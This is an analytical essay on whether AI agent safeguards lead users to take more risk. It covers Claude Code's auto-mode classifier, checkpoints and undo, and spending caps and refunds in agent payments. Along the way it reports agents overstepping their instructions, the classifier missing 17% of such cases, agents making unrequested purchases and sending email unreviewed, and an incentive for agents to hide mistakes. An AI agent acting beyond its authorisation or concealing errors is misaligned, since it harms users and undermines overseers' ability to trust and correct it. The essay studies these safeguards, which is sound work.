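In the early 1970s, the US government began requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin. *The Lulling Effect* (1984), by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, found no sign that the caps had reduced aspirin poisonings beyond the existing trend. The share of these poisonings involving bottles with safety caps rose from 40% in 1972 to 73% in 1978, and by then nearly half came from bottles left open. Poisonings from painkillers that did not yet need the caps increased. Viscusi argued that the caps had lulled parents into taking less care with medicines in general, and estimated that this caused about 3,500 additional painkiller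 poisonings a year among children under five.

The two shares are weaker evidence than they look, because capped bottles were bound to account for a larger share of poisonings as they replaced ordinary ones, even if each bottle was safer. The estimate of 3,500 depends on a forecast of what would have happened without the caps, and Joksch raised the same problem with Peltzman's figures. Some parents may also have left bottles open because the caps were hard to use, much as a developer might bypass permission checks to avoid the prompts, rather than because the caps lulled them.

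Later research on deaths went against Viscusi. Gregory Rodgers of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, in *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996), estimated that the caps had cut child deaths from those drugs by 45%, preventing about 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992. In a 2002 study of aspirin, he estimated a 34% reduction. His agency enforces the packaging rules, so he had a stake in the result. Deaths and poisonings can also change by different amounts, for instance if a stiff cap limits how many tablets a child gets before someone notices. Still, these estimates make it hard to believe that careless parents cancelled the whole benefit.

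Viscusi's argument is still interesting because he found an increase in poisonings from medicines without the new caps. If parents did become less careful with all medicines, children were less protected from the ones whose caps hadn't changed. The equivalent for agents would be a user who learns that a reviewing model checks shell commands and then stops reading edits inside the project, even though Claude Code doesn't send those edits to the reviewing model.

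In *Influence of safety gear on parental perceptions of injury risk and tolerance for children's risk taking* (2002), the psychologist Barbara Morrongiello and her coauthor Major asked parents how much risk they would let their child take in ordinary play, with and without protective gear. Parents said they would allow more risk with the gear on. Children seem to respond in the same way. In a later experiment by Morrongiello and colleagues, children aged 7 to 12 went through an obstacle course faster and more recklessly when they wore safety gear. Allowing a child more risk corresponds to granting an agent broader permissions. However, like the survey answers about isolated environments, the parents' answers describe what people say they would do, not what they did.

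For *Are parents just treading water?* (2013), Morrongiello and colleagues surveyed parents of children aged 2 to 5 up to four times over eight months of swimming lessons. As the lessons went on, parents rated their children as better swimmers and more able to keep themselves safe near water, and therefore thought they needed less supervision. The researchers followed the same parents, so a changing mix of people can't explain the result.

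Some of that confidence was presumably justified, since the children were getting older and learning to swim. The danger is that parents extend it too far. A three-year-old who can cross a pool with an instructor beside her may still drown if she falls into a pond in her clothes. Similarly, a user who has seen an agent handle a hundred code changes correctly has good reason to check code changes less, but little evidence of how the agent will behave with a production database. The study measured parents' beliefs and did not observe how closely they watched their children.

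### When automatic review replaces a careful reader

Whether automatic review protects users better depends on how they handled the prompts it replaces. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully.

Auto mode also suspends allow-rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because commands that matched them would bypass the classifier. The rules return when the user leaves auto mode. For a user who had allowed every Python command, the classifier now checks those commands without adding more routine prompts.

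According to Anthropic, repeated approval prompts had been pushing engineers at Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode, towards bypassing the checks altogether.

The size of the gain or loss depends on how good the classifier is. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it let 17% through. The next table uses that figure, assumes that users of auto mode check nothing themselves, and uses an invented miss rate for the careful reader.

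| What the user did before | Harmful actions missed before | Missed with automatic review | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed all checks | 100% | 17% | −83% |
| Clicked through, like the paid testers | 86% | 17% | −80% |
| Read every prompt carefully | 10% | 17% | +70% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The careful reader would be no worse off switching if the rate were at the bottom of that range, but her harm would triple if it were at the top. The cases also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

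Automatic review can reduce average harm while leaving careful users worse off. Suppose that out of 100 users, 25 bypass all checks, 65 click through approval prompts and 10 read them carefully, and that each user's agent attempts the same amount of harm. Moving everyone to automatic review cuts total harm by 79%. If the careful readers are careful because they have ten times as much at stake, the total still falls by 65%, but their share of it rises from 11% to 53%.

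People with more at stake may not read more carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. If that holds more widely, a company can't identify careful readers by looking at who does the most dangerous work.

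The losses so far come from the product's design. Users would add to them if they trusted the classifier enough to hand over more dangerous work or stop reading finished changes. A user who used to bypass all checks could expose the agent to nearly six times as much potential harm before she was as badly off as she had been without them. A user who read approval prompts carefully is already less safe in auto mode, and every extra risk she takes makes it worse. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but in auto mode they have to remember to do it, because most of the prompts that used to remind them are gone.

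## Does undo lead users to hand over riskier work?

Users in auto mode see few prompts, so when a mistake gets through, many of them will rely on undo to fix it. Undo is the safeguard most like anti-lock brakes, so if any safeguard encourages users to hand over riskier work, we would expect undo to. The resulting harm would depend largely on what undo can't restore.

### What a checkpoint restores

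According to Anthropic, Claude Code's checkpoints cover changes that the agent makes to files with its own editing tools. They don't cover changes that the agent makes through shell commands, and they usually don't cover edits by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts for part of a job. They also normally miss changes that the user makes by hand or that another session makes at the same time. Claude Code skips linked files, which appear in one folder but share their contents with another location, and warns the user how many it skipped. By default, it deletes the saved copies about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control, such as Git, for permanent history.

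A partial restoration can be worse than none. Suppose the agent rewrites the payments module with its editing tools and then runs a command that changes the structure of the database. Rewinding restores the old code but not the old database structure, and the old code may not work with the new structure. The developer who went to lunch could break a system that would have worked if she had left the agent's changes alone.

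No checkpoint can recall a message the agent has sent or a payment it has completed. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The user, or the agent acting for her, must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the last condition once the customer has received it, even if the agent can delete its own copy.

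Many of the tools that companies offer to agents have effects that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes by how hard their effects are to undo. Of the 203 tools above the lowest class, which is for actions such as reading, they put 115, or 57%, in the highest. Sufi later reviewed a sample of these draft ratings and settled on 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher, so the draft may understate how hard the effects are to undo. But most of the new ratings were AI suggestions that Sufi approved in batches. The count of tools also doesn't measure how often agents use them.

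Undo can also cause new harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a file to its state before the agent's edit erased work that someone else had added since. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping changes still needed another decision.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, describes a different danger with payments. After a restore, an agent tends to word a repeated request slightly differently, so the outside service treats it as new and the user pays twice. A system can prevent this by recording each irreversible action and reusing the recorded result instead of sending the request again. The survey found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any way to roll back.

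### Handing over the whole job

In an invented example, a manager handles 100 customer accounts a month. For each account, an agent corrects the records in a file, and the manager then emails the customer a bill. The agent damages the records in 5% of accounts, and each mistake does 2 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10 units a month.

The manager then gets an undo feature that reverses 90% of the damage to the records. She is pleased with it and lets the agent send the bills as well. The agent sends a wrong bill for 1% of accounts, and each one does 12 units of damage, because the customer may pay it, complain or leave.

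| | Before | Undo, same work | Undo, whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from damaged records | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm from wrong bills | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total harm | 10 | 1 | 13 |

Undo should have removed 9 units of harm, but the manager's response added 12, so the offset is 133%. She is worse off than without undo, even though undo works as well as before and 99 out of 100 bills the agent sends are correct.

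A better undo feature would barely help, because undo can't reverse the added harm. The earlier break-even rule shows that strengthening a safeguard makes a backfire less likely when the safeguard acts on all of the incoming harm. Here, the offset is the added harm divided by the harm that undo removes. Even if undo reversed every mistake in the records, the offset would still be 120%. With the original undo feature, the offset would fall below 100% only if the agent sent fewer than one wrong bill in 133.

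The example assumes that the manager never sent a wrong bill herself. If she used to get one in 200 wrong, her mistakes were already causing 6 units of harm. Handing over the bills then adds only 6 units, and the offset falls to 67%. The danger therefore depends on how much worse the agent is than the person it replaces, and an agent more accurate than she is would reduce the harm further.

She might hand over the bills because she believes that undo covers them. This is a coverage gap, and a clear explanation might change her mind. Or she may know that undo doesn't cover them, but find the job awkward to split. If the agent corrects the records overnight and then has to wait until morning for her to send the bills, she loses much of the time she hoped to save. Telling her what undo covers won't help with that, but it would help if the agent prepared all the bills and let her check them together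 before it sent any.

Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996), in *Alas I am Undone*, made a similar argument about Microsoft Word. In Word 5.1, undo nearly always worked, but a user who deleted some text and then switched to outline view couldn't get the text back. They reasoned that people experiment more once they are used to undo, so they make more mistakes, including some that undo can't fix. Those losses would not have happened if Word had never offered undo. They gave examples but did not measure anyone's behaviour.

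If undo fixes 99% of mistakes and the rest are no more serious, users would have to make 100 times as many mistakes to lose the whole benefit. This suggests that in Word, an undo command that works 99% of the time is usually no worse than none, and Dix and colleagues did not claim that it is worse. Agents are different because the actions that undo can't reverse are often the ones that do the most harm when they go wrong. Deleting a paragraph in Word does about the same harm whether or not the user has switched views, but a wrong bill does much more harm than a wrong entry in a file.

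### Developers who let the agent guess

The manager chose to hand over more, but the people who build agents can also respond to undo, and Bhatia and Neuman's moral hazard hypothesis is mainly about them. An agent can estimate how likely it is that an action matches what the user wants, act if the estimate is above a cutoff, and otherwise ask the user. Lowering the cutoff makes the agent interrupt the user less often but guess wrong more often.

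Easy recovery gives developers a reason to lower the confidence cutoff at which an agent acts without asking, because users notice questions but may never notice a wrong guess that the system repairs in the background. A low cutoff does little damage if it applies only to reversible actions. Bhatia and Neuman recommend something close to this, with the agent needing more confidence the more permanent the action is. Lowering a single cutoff for all actions causes trouble when an action can't be reversed. In their example, an assistant pays a holding deposit on a rented flat, and if the application fails, the tenant loses the deposit and no rollback can recover it.

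Bhatia and Neuman write mostly about developers, but they also warn that making some steps easy to undo changes how people treat the steps that can't be undone. The manager's decision about the bills is an example. Bhatia and Neuman have not measured either effect.

Interviews with developers give the hypothesis some indirect support. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents. Some teams were reluctant to add safeguards that might reduce an agent's performance, even when they recognised the danger. One builder said, "we run with our eyes closed and deal with problems when they occur". Bhatia and Neuman would predict this attitude, because dealing with problems afterwards is easier when recovery takes little effort. But the interviews don't show that easy recovery caused it, and teams in a hurry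 might behave the same way without undo.

Bhatia and Neuman propose countering the hazard by leaving a permanent mark on an agent's record whenever it causes a rollback, even if the rollback repaired everything. Other systems would then trust that agent less. Bhatia and Neuman compare this with aviation safety programmes, which record near-misses even though nobody was hurt.

The permanent penalty could discourage useful rollbacks. Suppose two agents each make 10 mistakes in a month. One rolls back all 10, and the other rolls back 4 and leaves 6 in place. The second agent gets the better record, although it did more harm. A developer whose business depends on a good record would then have a reason to make its agent slower to report mistakes. Aviation programmes often deal with this problem by protecting people from punishment when they report near-misses.

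A fairer rule would penalise every mistake and add a larger penalty when the agent fails to repair it. Someone would then have to find the mistakes that nobody rolled back, which is much harder than counting rollbacks. The penalties would restrain developers only if a poor record had consequences for them, such as losing customers or access to other companies' systems. They wouldn't directly stop a user like the manager from handing over more work than undo can cover.

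### Whether users hold back what they can't undo

The manager would have avoided the loss if she had handled the bills herself. Some evidence suggests that users treat actions they can't undo differently. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students gave seven ratings from 1 to 5, including how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

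| Task | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out on both scales. OpenClaw sent it without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students named this as a concern. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have stopped for a person to review it.

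The last task complicates the result. Pochampally and colleagues had classed it as irreversible and given it the highest stakes, yet students were less concerned about approving the agent's actions there than in any other task. This is probably because the agent only identified the right file, so students could check the answer before anything irreversible happened. They seem to have responded to what the agent did rather than to how serious the subject was.

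However, the study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of another person seeing the email. Students also rated the agent as less successful at the email (3.70) than at the other tasks (4.30 or higher), which may explain some of the lower trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order. Wanting the agent to ask first is also different from refusing to delegate. All the students used the agent for the email because the study required it, so their ratings don't show which tasks they would have kept for themselves.

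*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) observed people's behavior and found less caution. In the study, 73 undergraduates were given 16 tasks in a web application for managing posts and users. Of these, 23 worked only by hand, 25 could also delegate to an AI assistant, and 25 had the same choice but were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

Dizon and colleagues expected people to use the assistant less for riskier operations, and measured use by counting the messages participants exchanged with it. The average was 0.39 messages per task for both reading and deleting records, 0.35 for creating them and 0.25 for changing them. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.086), and participants did not appear to avoid using the assistant for deletion, the most destructive operation. About half of the variation in assistant use came from differences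 between people.

Dizon and colleagues call this result inconclusive. People may handle risk by wording requests more carefully instead of making fewer, which a message count would not detect. The count also doesn't directly measure how many tasks people delegated, because a difficult task may take several messages. Half of the participants with an assistant had been told to rely on it. The records belonged to an application built for the study, so deleting one probably felt less serious than sending a professor an unfinished email.

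The two results are therefore compatible. Students may care a great deal about what other people see and much less about deletions in a test system. If that holds in ordinary use, the manager would probably want to check the bills but might not hesitate to let an agent delete old records that nobody has backed up.

Participants in each study worked with a fixed set of tools, and neither study compared people who could undo the agent's actions with people who couldn't. We therefore can't tell from either study whether adding undo would have led participants to delegate more.

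The studies do help identify which users would be at risk. Someone who delegates the same work however dangerous it is, as many participants in Dizon's study may have done, won't change her behaviour when undo makes it safer, so she keeps the whole benefit. Someone who responds to reversibility and judges it correctly will delegate more of the work that undo covers and do the rest herself. Her extra delegation offsets some of the protection, but undo still covers the extra work. The offset can be very large for someone who responds strongly to undo and is wrong about what it covers, or who is right but also delegates work it doesn't cover because that is convenient.

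### Experiments that changed how easy it was to undo

Research outside AI has tested the effect of undo more directly. In *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) had participants solve a puzzle on a computer and varied only how easy the undo command was to use. When undo was easier, participants planned less before acting and needed more moves to solve the puzzle.

This is the clearest experimental evidence that undo changes how careful people are, because the researchers changed nothing else about the task. But taking a few more moves to solve a puzzle does no harm, and planning less may be sensible when mistakes are easy to fix. The result supports the idea that users with undo will write vaguer instructions for agents or skip reading an agent's plan. It doesn't show that they will give agents more dangerous work, because every participant worked on the same puzzle.

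People who have used undo sometimes describe themselves as bolder. In *Just Undo It* (2024), a study of undo in shared virtual reality, participants used the feature whenever they had it and felt more successful, though they did not necessarily do better. Some said they were "not afraid to make mistakes" and were willing to "take risks". These remarks are consistent with risk compensation, but they don't show how much extra risk anyone took or whether harm followed.

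Shoppers also seem to buy more when they can return their purchases. Peer and Acquisti (2016), in *The impact of reversibility on the decision to disclose personal information*, note that earlier research on return policies found this effect. A shopper who returns a coat usually gets back most of what she paid, so the protection covers most of the extra risk she takes. She is in a similar position to a user who delegates more file edits because she can restore the files.

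In Peer and Acquisti's experiments, telling people that they could later revise the personal information they disclosed made them more careful about what they disclosed, not less. Telling people that they couldn't revise it also made them more careful. Both groups were compared with people who were told nothing about revision.

Kormylo and Adjerid, in *Reconsidering Privacy Choices*, found a similar pattern in an online experiment. Participants answered sensitive questions about topics such as their sexual behaviour or criminal history, and could stay anonymous or log in, which linked their answers to a profile. The table shows how many logged in when the anonymous option was preselected.

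| What participants learned about the decision | Share who logged in |
|---|---|
| They could reverse it | 47% |
| They could not reverse it | 46% |
| Nothing about reversing it | 56% |

The group told it could reverse the decision logged in less often than the group told nothing, and about as often as the group told it couldn't reverse the decision. It should have logged in most often if reversibility made people bolder. Kormylo and Adjerid suggest that either message reminds people that their privacy is at risk.

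This is good evidence that undo doesn't always encourage risk-taking, but it may not apply well to agents. Participants may have realised that withdrawing an answer can't make someone forget it, which would make the promised protection weak. They also learned about reversibility from a message just before they decided. An agent user may see a similar message once, but after she has restored her files fifty times, undo is more likely to feel like part of the tool than a reminder of danger. Because the message can remind users of danger, it might be more useful just before an action that undo can't reverse.

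The preselected option affected participants' choices much more than reversibility did. Across all the messages, about 92% of participants logged in when the form preselected logging in, compared with 51% when it preselected anonymity. That 41-point difference is more than four times the largest difference between the messages in the table. If agent users are similar, whether an agent sends emails without asking by default may affect what they delegate more than whether they have undo. A company could let the agent edit files freely, since checkpoints can undo those edits, and have it wait for approval by default before it sends anything.

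## Do spending caps lead users to authorise more?

Approving every payment takes time, so a company may instead let an agent pay on its own up to a limit. Of the four safeguards, a cap on total spending looked the most likely to keep its benefit. A cap on each purchase is weaker, because the user can respond by authorising more purchases.

### What a cap limits

A cap of $100 per purchase doesn't limit how often the agent buys, so 20 bad purchases could still cost $2,000. A monthly cap of $300 does limit the total, but the agent can spend all of it on small mistakes that the user never notices. Someone who runs four agents, each with its own $300 monthly cap, has authorised $1,200 a month, even if she thinks of her limit as $300.

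Changing a spending cap can reset the count of what an agent has already spent. Dakota, a company whose software gives agents spending permissions called mandates, used to make users cancel a mandate and create a new one to change its cap. According to Dakota's documentation, this "silently gave the agent a fresh budget". An agent that had spent 9,000 of a monthly cap of 10,000, and then got a new cap of 20,000, could have spent 29,000 that month. Users can now amend the existing mandate, so the same agent could spend only 11,000 more.

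A cap also limits only the price of a purchase, which can differ a lot from the harm the purchase causes. A $90 train ticket for the wrong day fits under a $100 cap but could make the user miss a job interview.

### How one payment scheme encodes a limit

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, a draft specification for proving what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a racket and some balls "under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Three parties then sign digital records:

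1. The company that provides the user's payment credential signs a record that links her identity and card to a key on her device. It lasts about a year.
2. The user's device signs her limits and names the agent that may act within them. This record lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. The agent chooses the items and signs the final payment for the card network and the final order for the merchant. These records last about five minutes, and a shared code ties them together so that the payment can't be attached to a different order.

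The payment companies can then check the agent's purchase against the limits the user signed, and can enforce those on the amount, payee and merchant. The product's name, brand, colour and size are included only for information, so a child's racket for $290 from Tennis Warehouse would pass the enforceable checks. Bhatia and Neuman consider the engineering sound but object to the word "verifiable" in the product's name. They argue that a system can confirm that a purchase stayed within budget but can only estimate whether it was what the user wanted. Users may take "verifiable" to mean that the system has confirmed both, which would widen the coverage gap.

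Verifiable Intent has a mode in which the user approves the exact basket and price. In the autonomous mode, she sets limits instead and need not be present when the agent pays. The autonomous mode therefore replaces her approval of the exact purchase with a cap, although a product could use both.

The scheme works alongside Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards, says that AP2 defines how users express their permission and Verifiable Intent supplies the proof of it. AP2's *Payment Mandate* has a separate rule for each kind of cap. An amount range limits a single payment. A recurrence rule sets how often the agent may reuse the permission, for example monthly and at most 12 times. A budget limits the total across all payments under the mandate. Before each payment, whoever checks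 the budget must add the new amount to what the agent has already spent, and refuse the payment if the total exceeds the budget.

Keeping that total is harder than checking one payment because it requires knowing about all the earlier ones. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries. Its fourth purchase could exceed the limit even though the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. EMVCo, which writes technical standards for card payments, has proposed shared services where payment companies could register and look up such permissions. AP2's budget still covers only one mandate, so a user who issues three has to add up the limits herself.

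Mastercard expects these records to make people more willing to delegate. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, offers consumers "peace of mind that delegation does not mean loss of control". If this reassurance works as intended, some users will delegate purchases they would otherwise have made themselves.

### Smaller losses, but more of them

In this invented example, a user at first approves each of the 4 purchases her agent makes in a month. Of these, 1% go wrong, losing her $200 on average. She then caps each purchase at $100, stops approving them and lets the agent make 20 a month. Without her approval, 3% go wrong, and each of those loses the full $100. The middle column shows the result if the cap had halved the average loss and she had changed nothing else.

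| | Approvals, no cap | $100 cap, same behaviour | $100 cap, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases a month | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Share that go wrong | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Average loss | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| Expected monthly loss | $8 | $4 | $60 |
| Chance of at least one loss in a month | 4% | 4% | 46% |

Her expected loss rises from $8 to $60 a month, even though the cap works and no single purchase can cost her more than $100. The cap would have saved her $4 a month on its own, but her response added $56, an offset of 1,400%. Under the break-even rule, doubling the incoming harm is enough to cancel a cap that halves each loss, and she multiplied it by fifteen.

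If the product removed her approvals when she turned on the cap, the higher error rate is part of the design. Her expected loss on the same 4 purchases would be $12 a month, up from $8, so the safeguard has no benefit for her behaviour to offset. It makes more sense to say that replacing approvals with a cap cost her $4 a month and the 16 extra purchases cost another $48.

She may still be right to authorise more purchases. Her expected loss rose by $52, so she gains overall if each of the 16 extra purchases is worth over $3.25 more to her than its price. Someone who hates shopping could easily value the time saved on each purchase at more than that.

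A monthly budget would have protected her much better. Suppose she limits the agent to $300 a month and 3% of that money still goes on wrong purchases. If a wrong purchase never costs more than its price, the expected loss is 3% of $300, or $9. It makes no difference whether the agent buys 3 things at $100 or 20 things at $15. In general:

Expected loss ≤ share of spending that goes wrong × budget

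A per-purchase cap does not limit total spending, because the number of purchases can keep growing. A total budget protects the user by limiting losses from the agent's mistakes as well as any extra spending she authorises because she feels protected. It also blocks purchases she wants, which gives her a reason to raise it.

### Raising the cap after a quiet month

Users will often raise a cap because nothing has gone wrong, which is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 3% of purchases go wrong and the agent makes 20 a month, the chance of a month without a mistake is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. If every user doubled her cap after each clean month, about 30% would have raised it from $100 to $400 after two months, although the agent had not improved. If they then let it make 20 purchases of $400 each month, each user's expected loss would be $240 a month.

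An agent would have to make about 100 purchases in a row without a mistake before a user could conclude, with 95% confidence, that its error rate was below 3%. Even that record would be weak evidence of its error rate on the more expensive purchases that a higher cap allows.

Some increases are justified, but it is a mistake for the user to treat an absence of large losses as evidence of the agent's good judgement. A $100 cap would have prevented large losses however bad that judgement was.

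### Experiments on people's own limits

The best-known evidence that a limit can raise spending comes from shopping. *When Budgeting Backfires* (Larson and Hamilton, 2012) found that people who set themselves a price limit could end up preferring more expensive, higher-quality products. Researchers asked two groups to choose a product from a category, but told one group to decide first how much they would aim to spend, and that group tended to pick more expensive items (Emory Business, 2013). Across six experiments, people who began with a price in mind spent up to 50% more, according to BYU Marriott's *Budgeting Backfires* (2012). That is the maximum, so the typical effect was smaller.

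Larson and Hamilton's explanation is that a limit makes people consider price first and quality afterwards. A shopper who plans to spend about $500 on a television looks only at models around that price. She then concentrates on quality, and the differences between the models look larger to her.

This isn't risk compensation, since nobody felt safer and a better television is not a harm. The effect also depends on how people perceive quality, whereas in autonomous mode the agent chooses the product. An agent told to spend "under $300" might well choose something close to $300, but that would be due to how the model behaves, and these experiments can't show whether it happens. They apply more directly to a user who sets a limit and then picks from the agent's suggestions.

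The effect also seems to depend on the type of limit. BYU News reports that budgets for a whole shopping trip still work, because a $100 grocery budget doesn't make a shopper exaggerate the difference between a $3 cheese and a $5 one. The arithmetic and the shopping experiments are therefore separate reasons to prefer a limit on total spending.

Research on privacy comes closer to risk compensation. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein looked for a Peltzman effect in what people reveal about themselves. They invited 132 students to fill in profiles for a new campus website and told them they could skip any question. Half learned that the site would publish every profile. The others learned that it would publish a random half, which was meant to make them feel less in control. Students who were sure of publication answered 80.8% of the intrusive questions, compared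 with 61.5% in the other group.

The second group faced less danger because half of their profiles would never appear. If we multiply the answers by the chance of publication, 81% of the intrusive questions would have been answered publicly in the first group and 31% in the second. The students responded to how much control they felt they had rather than how exposed they were. If we treat random publication as a safeguard, the students became more careful when they got it, and the offset was about −24%.

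A second experiment, with 200 students, also varied who could read the profiles. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if university staff could also read the profiles. When publication was certain, adding the staff made much less difference. Brandimarte and colleagues conclude that control over releasing information distracts people from what others may do with it. A third experiment increased people's control instead of reducing it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's (2012) summary of the overall finding, more privacy controls lead people to share more sensitive information with larger audiences.

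A spending cap gives the user similar control. She chooses the number herself, and it may draw her attention away from what the agent buys and from whom. The privacy result is therefore a good reason to look for the same effect in agents, but not a basis for estimating its size, because students on an imaginary website couldn't see the consequences of their answers, while a user with a cap can read her bank statement. Acquisti also worked on the experiments in which people were more careful when promised that they could revise their answers, so feeling in control doesn't always lead people to take more risk.

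### Limits that users write themselves

Yan used a simulated agent to compare prompts, automatic review and rules that users wrote in advance. The experiment included two purchases that nobody had asked for. The rules didn't specify amounts, so Yan didn't test a cap, but the results show how firmly people hold to limits they have set.

Of the 35 people who wrote rules, 31 chose "ask" for spending instead of setting a firm limit. Across all four categories, 81% of the rules were "ask". The agent therefore asked these users for approval, and they usually said yes.

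| Unrequested purchase | Approved when every action was asked | Approved with automatic review | Approved under the user's own "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |

Overall, the rate of blocked overreach differed by 20 percentage points (margin of error 8 to 32) between people with their own rules and people who decided on every action. Among the participants Yan had assigned at random, the gap was 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

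With a $100 per-purchase cap and no prompts, the agent would have bought the insurance and the lounge pass for everyone, because both cost far less than $100. By comparison, even the most permissive of these groups refused nearly 40% of the time. Some participants may have wanted the insurance, though.

People also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want an agent to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a participant with an "ask" rule later faced an unrequested action that she had said the agent should never take. She approved it in 24 of those cases. The equivalent for a cap would be an agent that reaches its limit and requests another $50 to finish the job. If users respond in the same way, a cap they can raise immediately will restrain them less than one they can raise only from the next day. But firm limits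 can also block necessary actions, and the "never" rules in the study blocked 11 that the user's own task required.

### Refunds

How much more users could authorise depends on how many purchases they now keep from agents. Mastercard reports that only one in ten people are willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. Mastercard sells the trust technology it proposes as the remedy, and the figure doesn't show how many more people would agree if they had a cap or a promise of a refund. If the figure is roughly right, though, most people are holding back, and a safeguard that reassures them could greatly increase their exposure.

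Moral hazard applies most directly to refunds, because somebody else pays for the mistake. In the invented example, each purchase under the $100 cap carried an expected loss of $3. If a payment company refunds 80% of any loss, the user expects to lose only $0.60 per purchase. She will then authorise a purchase that is worth $1 to her beyond its price, even though she and the payment company together expect to lose $3 on it. She can do this while fully understanding the cap, so a clearer explanation would not change her mind, but having to pay more of the loss might. If she had to bear the first $50 of each wrong purchase, her expected loss would rise to $1.50 and she would no longer authorise this one.

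The effect on total harm also depends on who pays the refund. A developer that has to refund its agent's mistakes gains a reason to prevent them. If that cut the error rate from 3% to 1%, total losses on the user's 20 purchases would fall from $60 to $20 a month.

Users may also expect more refunds than they get. Fourez presents Verifiable Intent as an audit trail for resolving disputes quickly and fairly, but Mastercard leaves the rules for resolving them out of the specification. If the agent buys the child's racket, the record will show that the user authorised up to $300 at that shop, and the merchant could use that record to refuse her a refund.

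## How an offset could be detected in agent deployments

Nobody has measured an offset among people who use agents. The closest evidence is Anthropic's comparison of harm in real Claude Code sessions, made when it announced in August 2026 that automatic review would become the default. The comparison favours automatic review, but it does not show how much users reduced the protection by changing their behaviour.

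### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic researchers studied Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. They had a model grade each session on two scales from 0 to 10. On the severity scale, 0 meant a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 or more, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

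Anthropic also reported that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans shipped about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. Combining the two results would require treating the percentages as rates over all sessions. Exposure would then have to grow 2.6-fold (6.3 ÷ 2.4) to cancel the drop from 6.3% to 2.4%. If exposure grew only as much as output, by 25%, the 2.4% would become 3.0% and users would keep most of the benefit.

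But the percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the pipeline may flag sessions more often in one mode than in the other. The numbers in the next table are invented, except for the two percentages Anthropic published.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 96 |
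| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.096% |

Here auto mode looks 2.6 times safer among flagged sessions but causes about 1.5 times as much harm overall. This could happen if auto mode sessions run longer, giving them more chances to trigger a flag. If the pipeline instead flags auto mode sessions less often, auto mode's true advantage is larger than the published figure. Anthropic's announcement gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions.

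Users also chose their mode. Auto mode was still a preview in May and June, and Anthropic made it generally available on 10 July. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026), administrators had to approve it first when it launched in March. Early users may therefore have worked in companies that were unusually keen on agents or unusually well organised.

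The same person may also choose different modes for different tasks. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* advises people to use auto mode where they trust the general direction of a task, "not as a replacement for review on sensitive operations". People who follow this advice keep their most dangerous work in Manual mode, so Manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if the classifier made no difference. Help Net Security wrote in *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) that manual approval was more than twice as likely to "result in" harmful actions, but this comparison can't support that causal claim.

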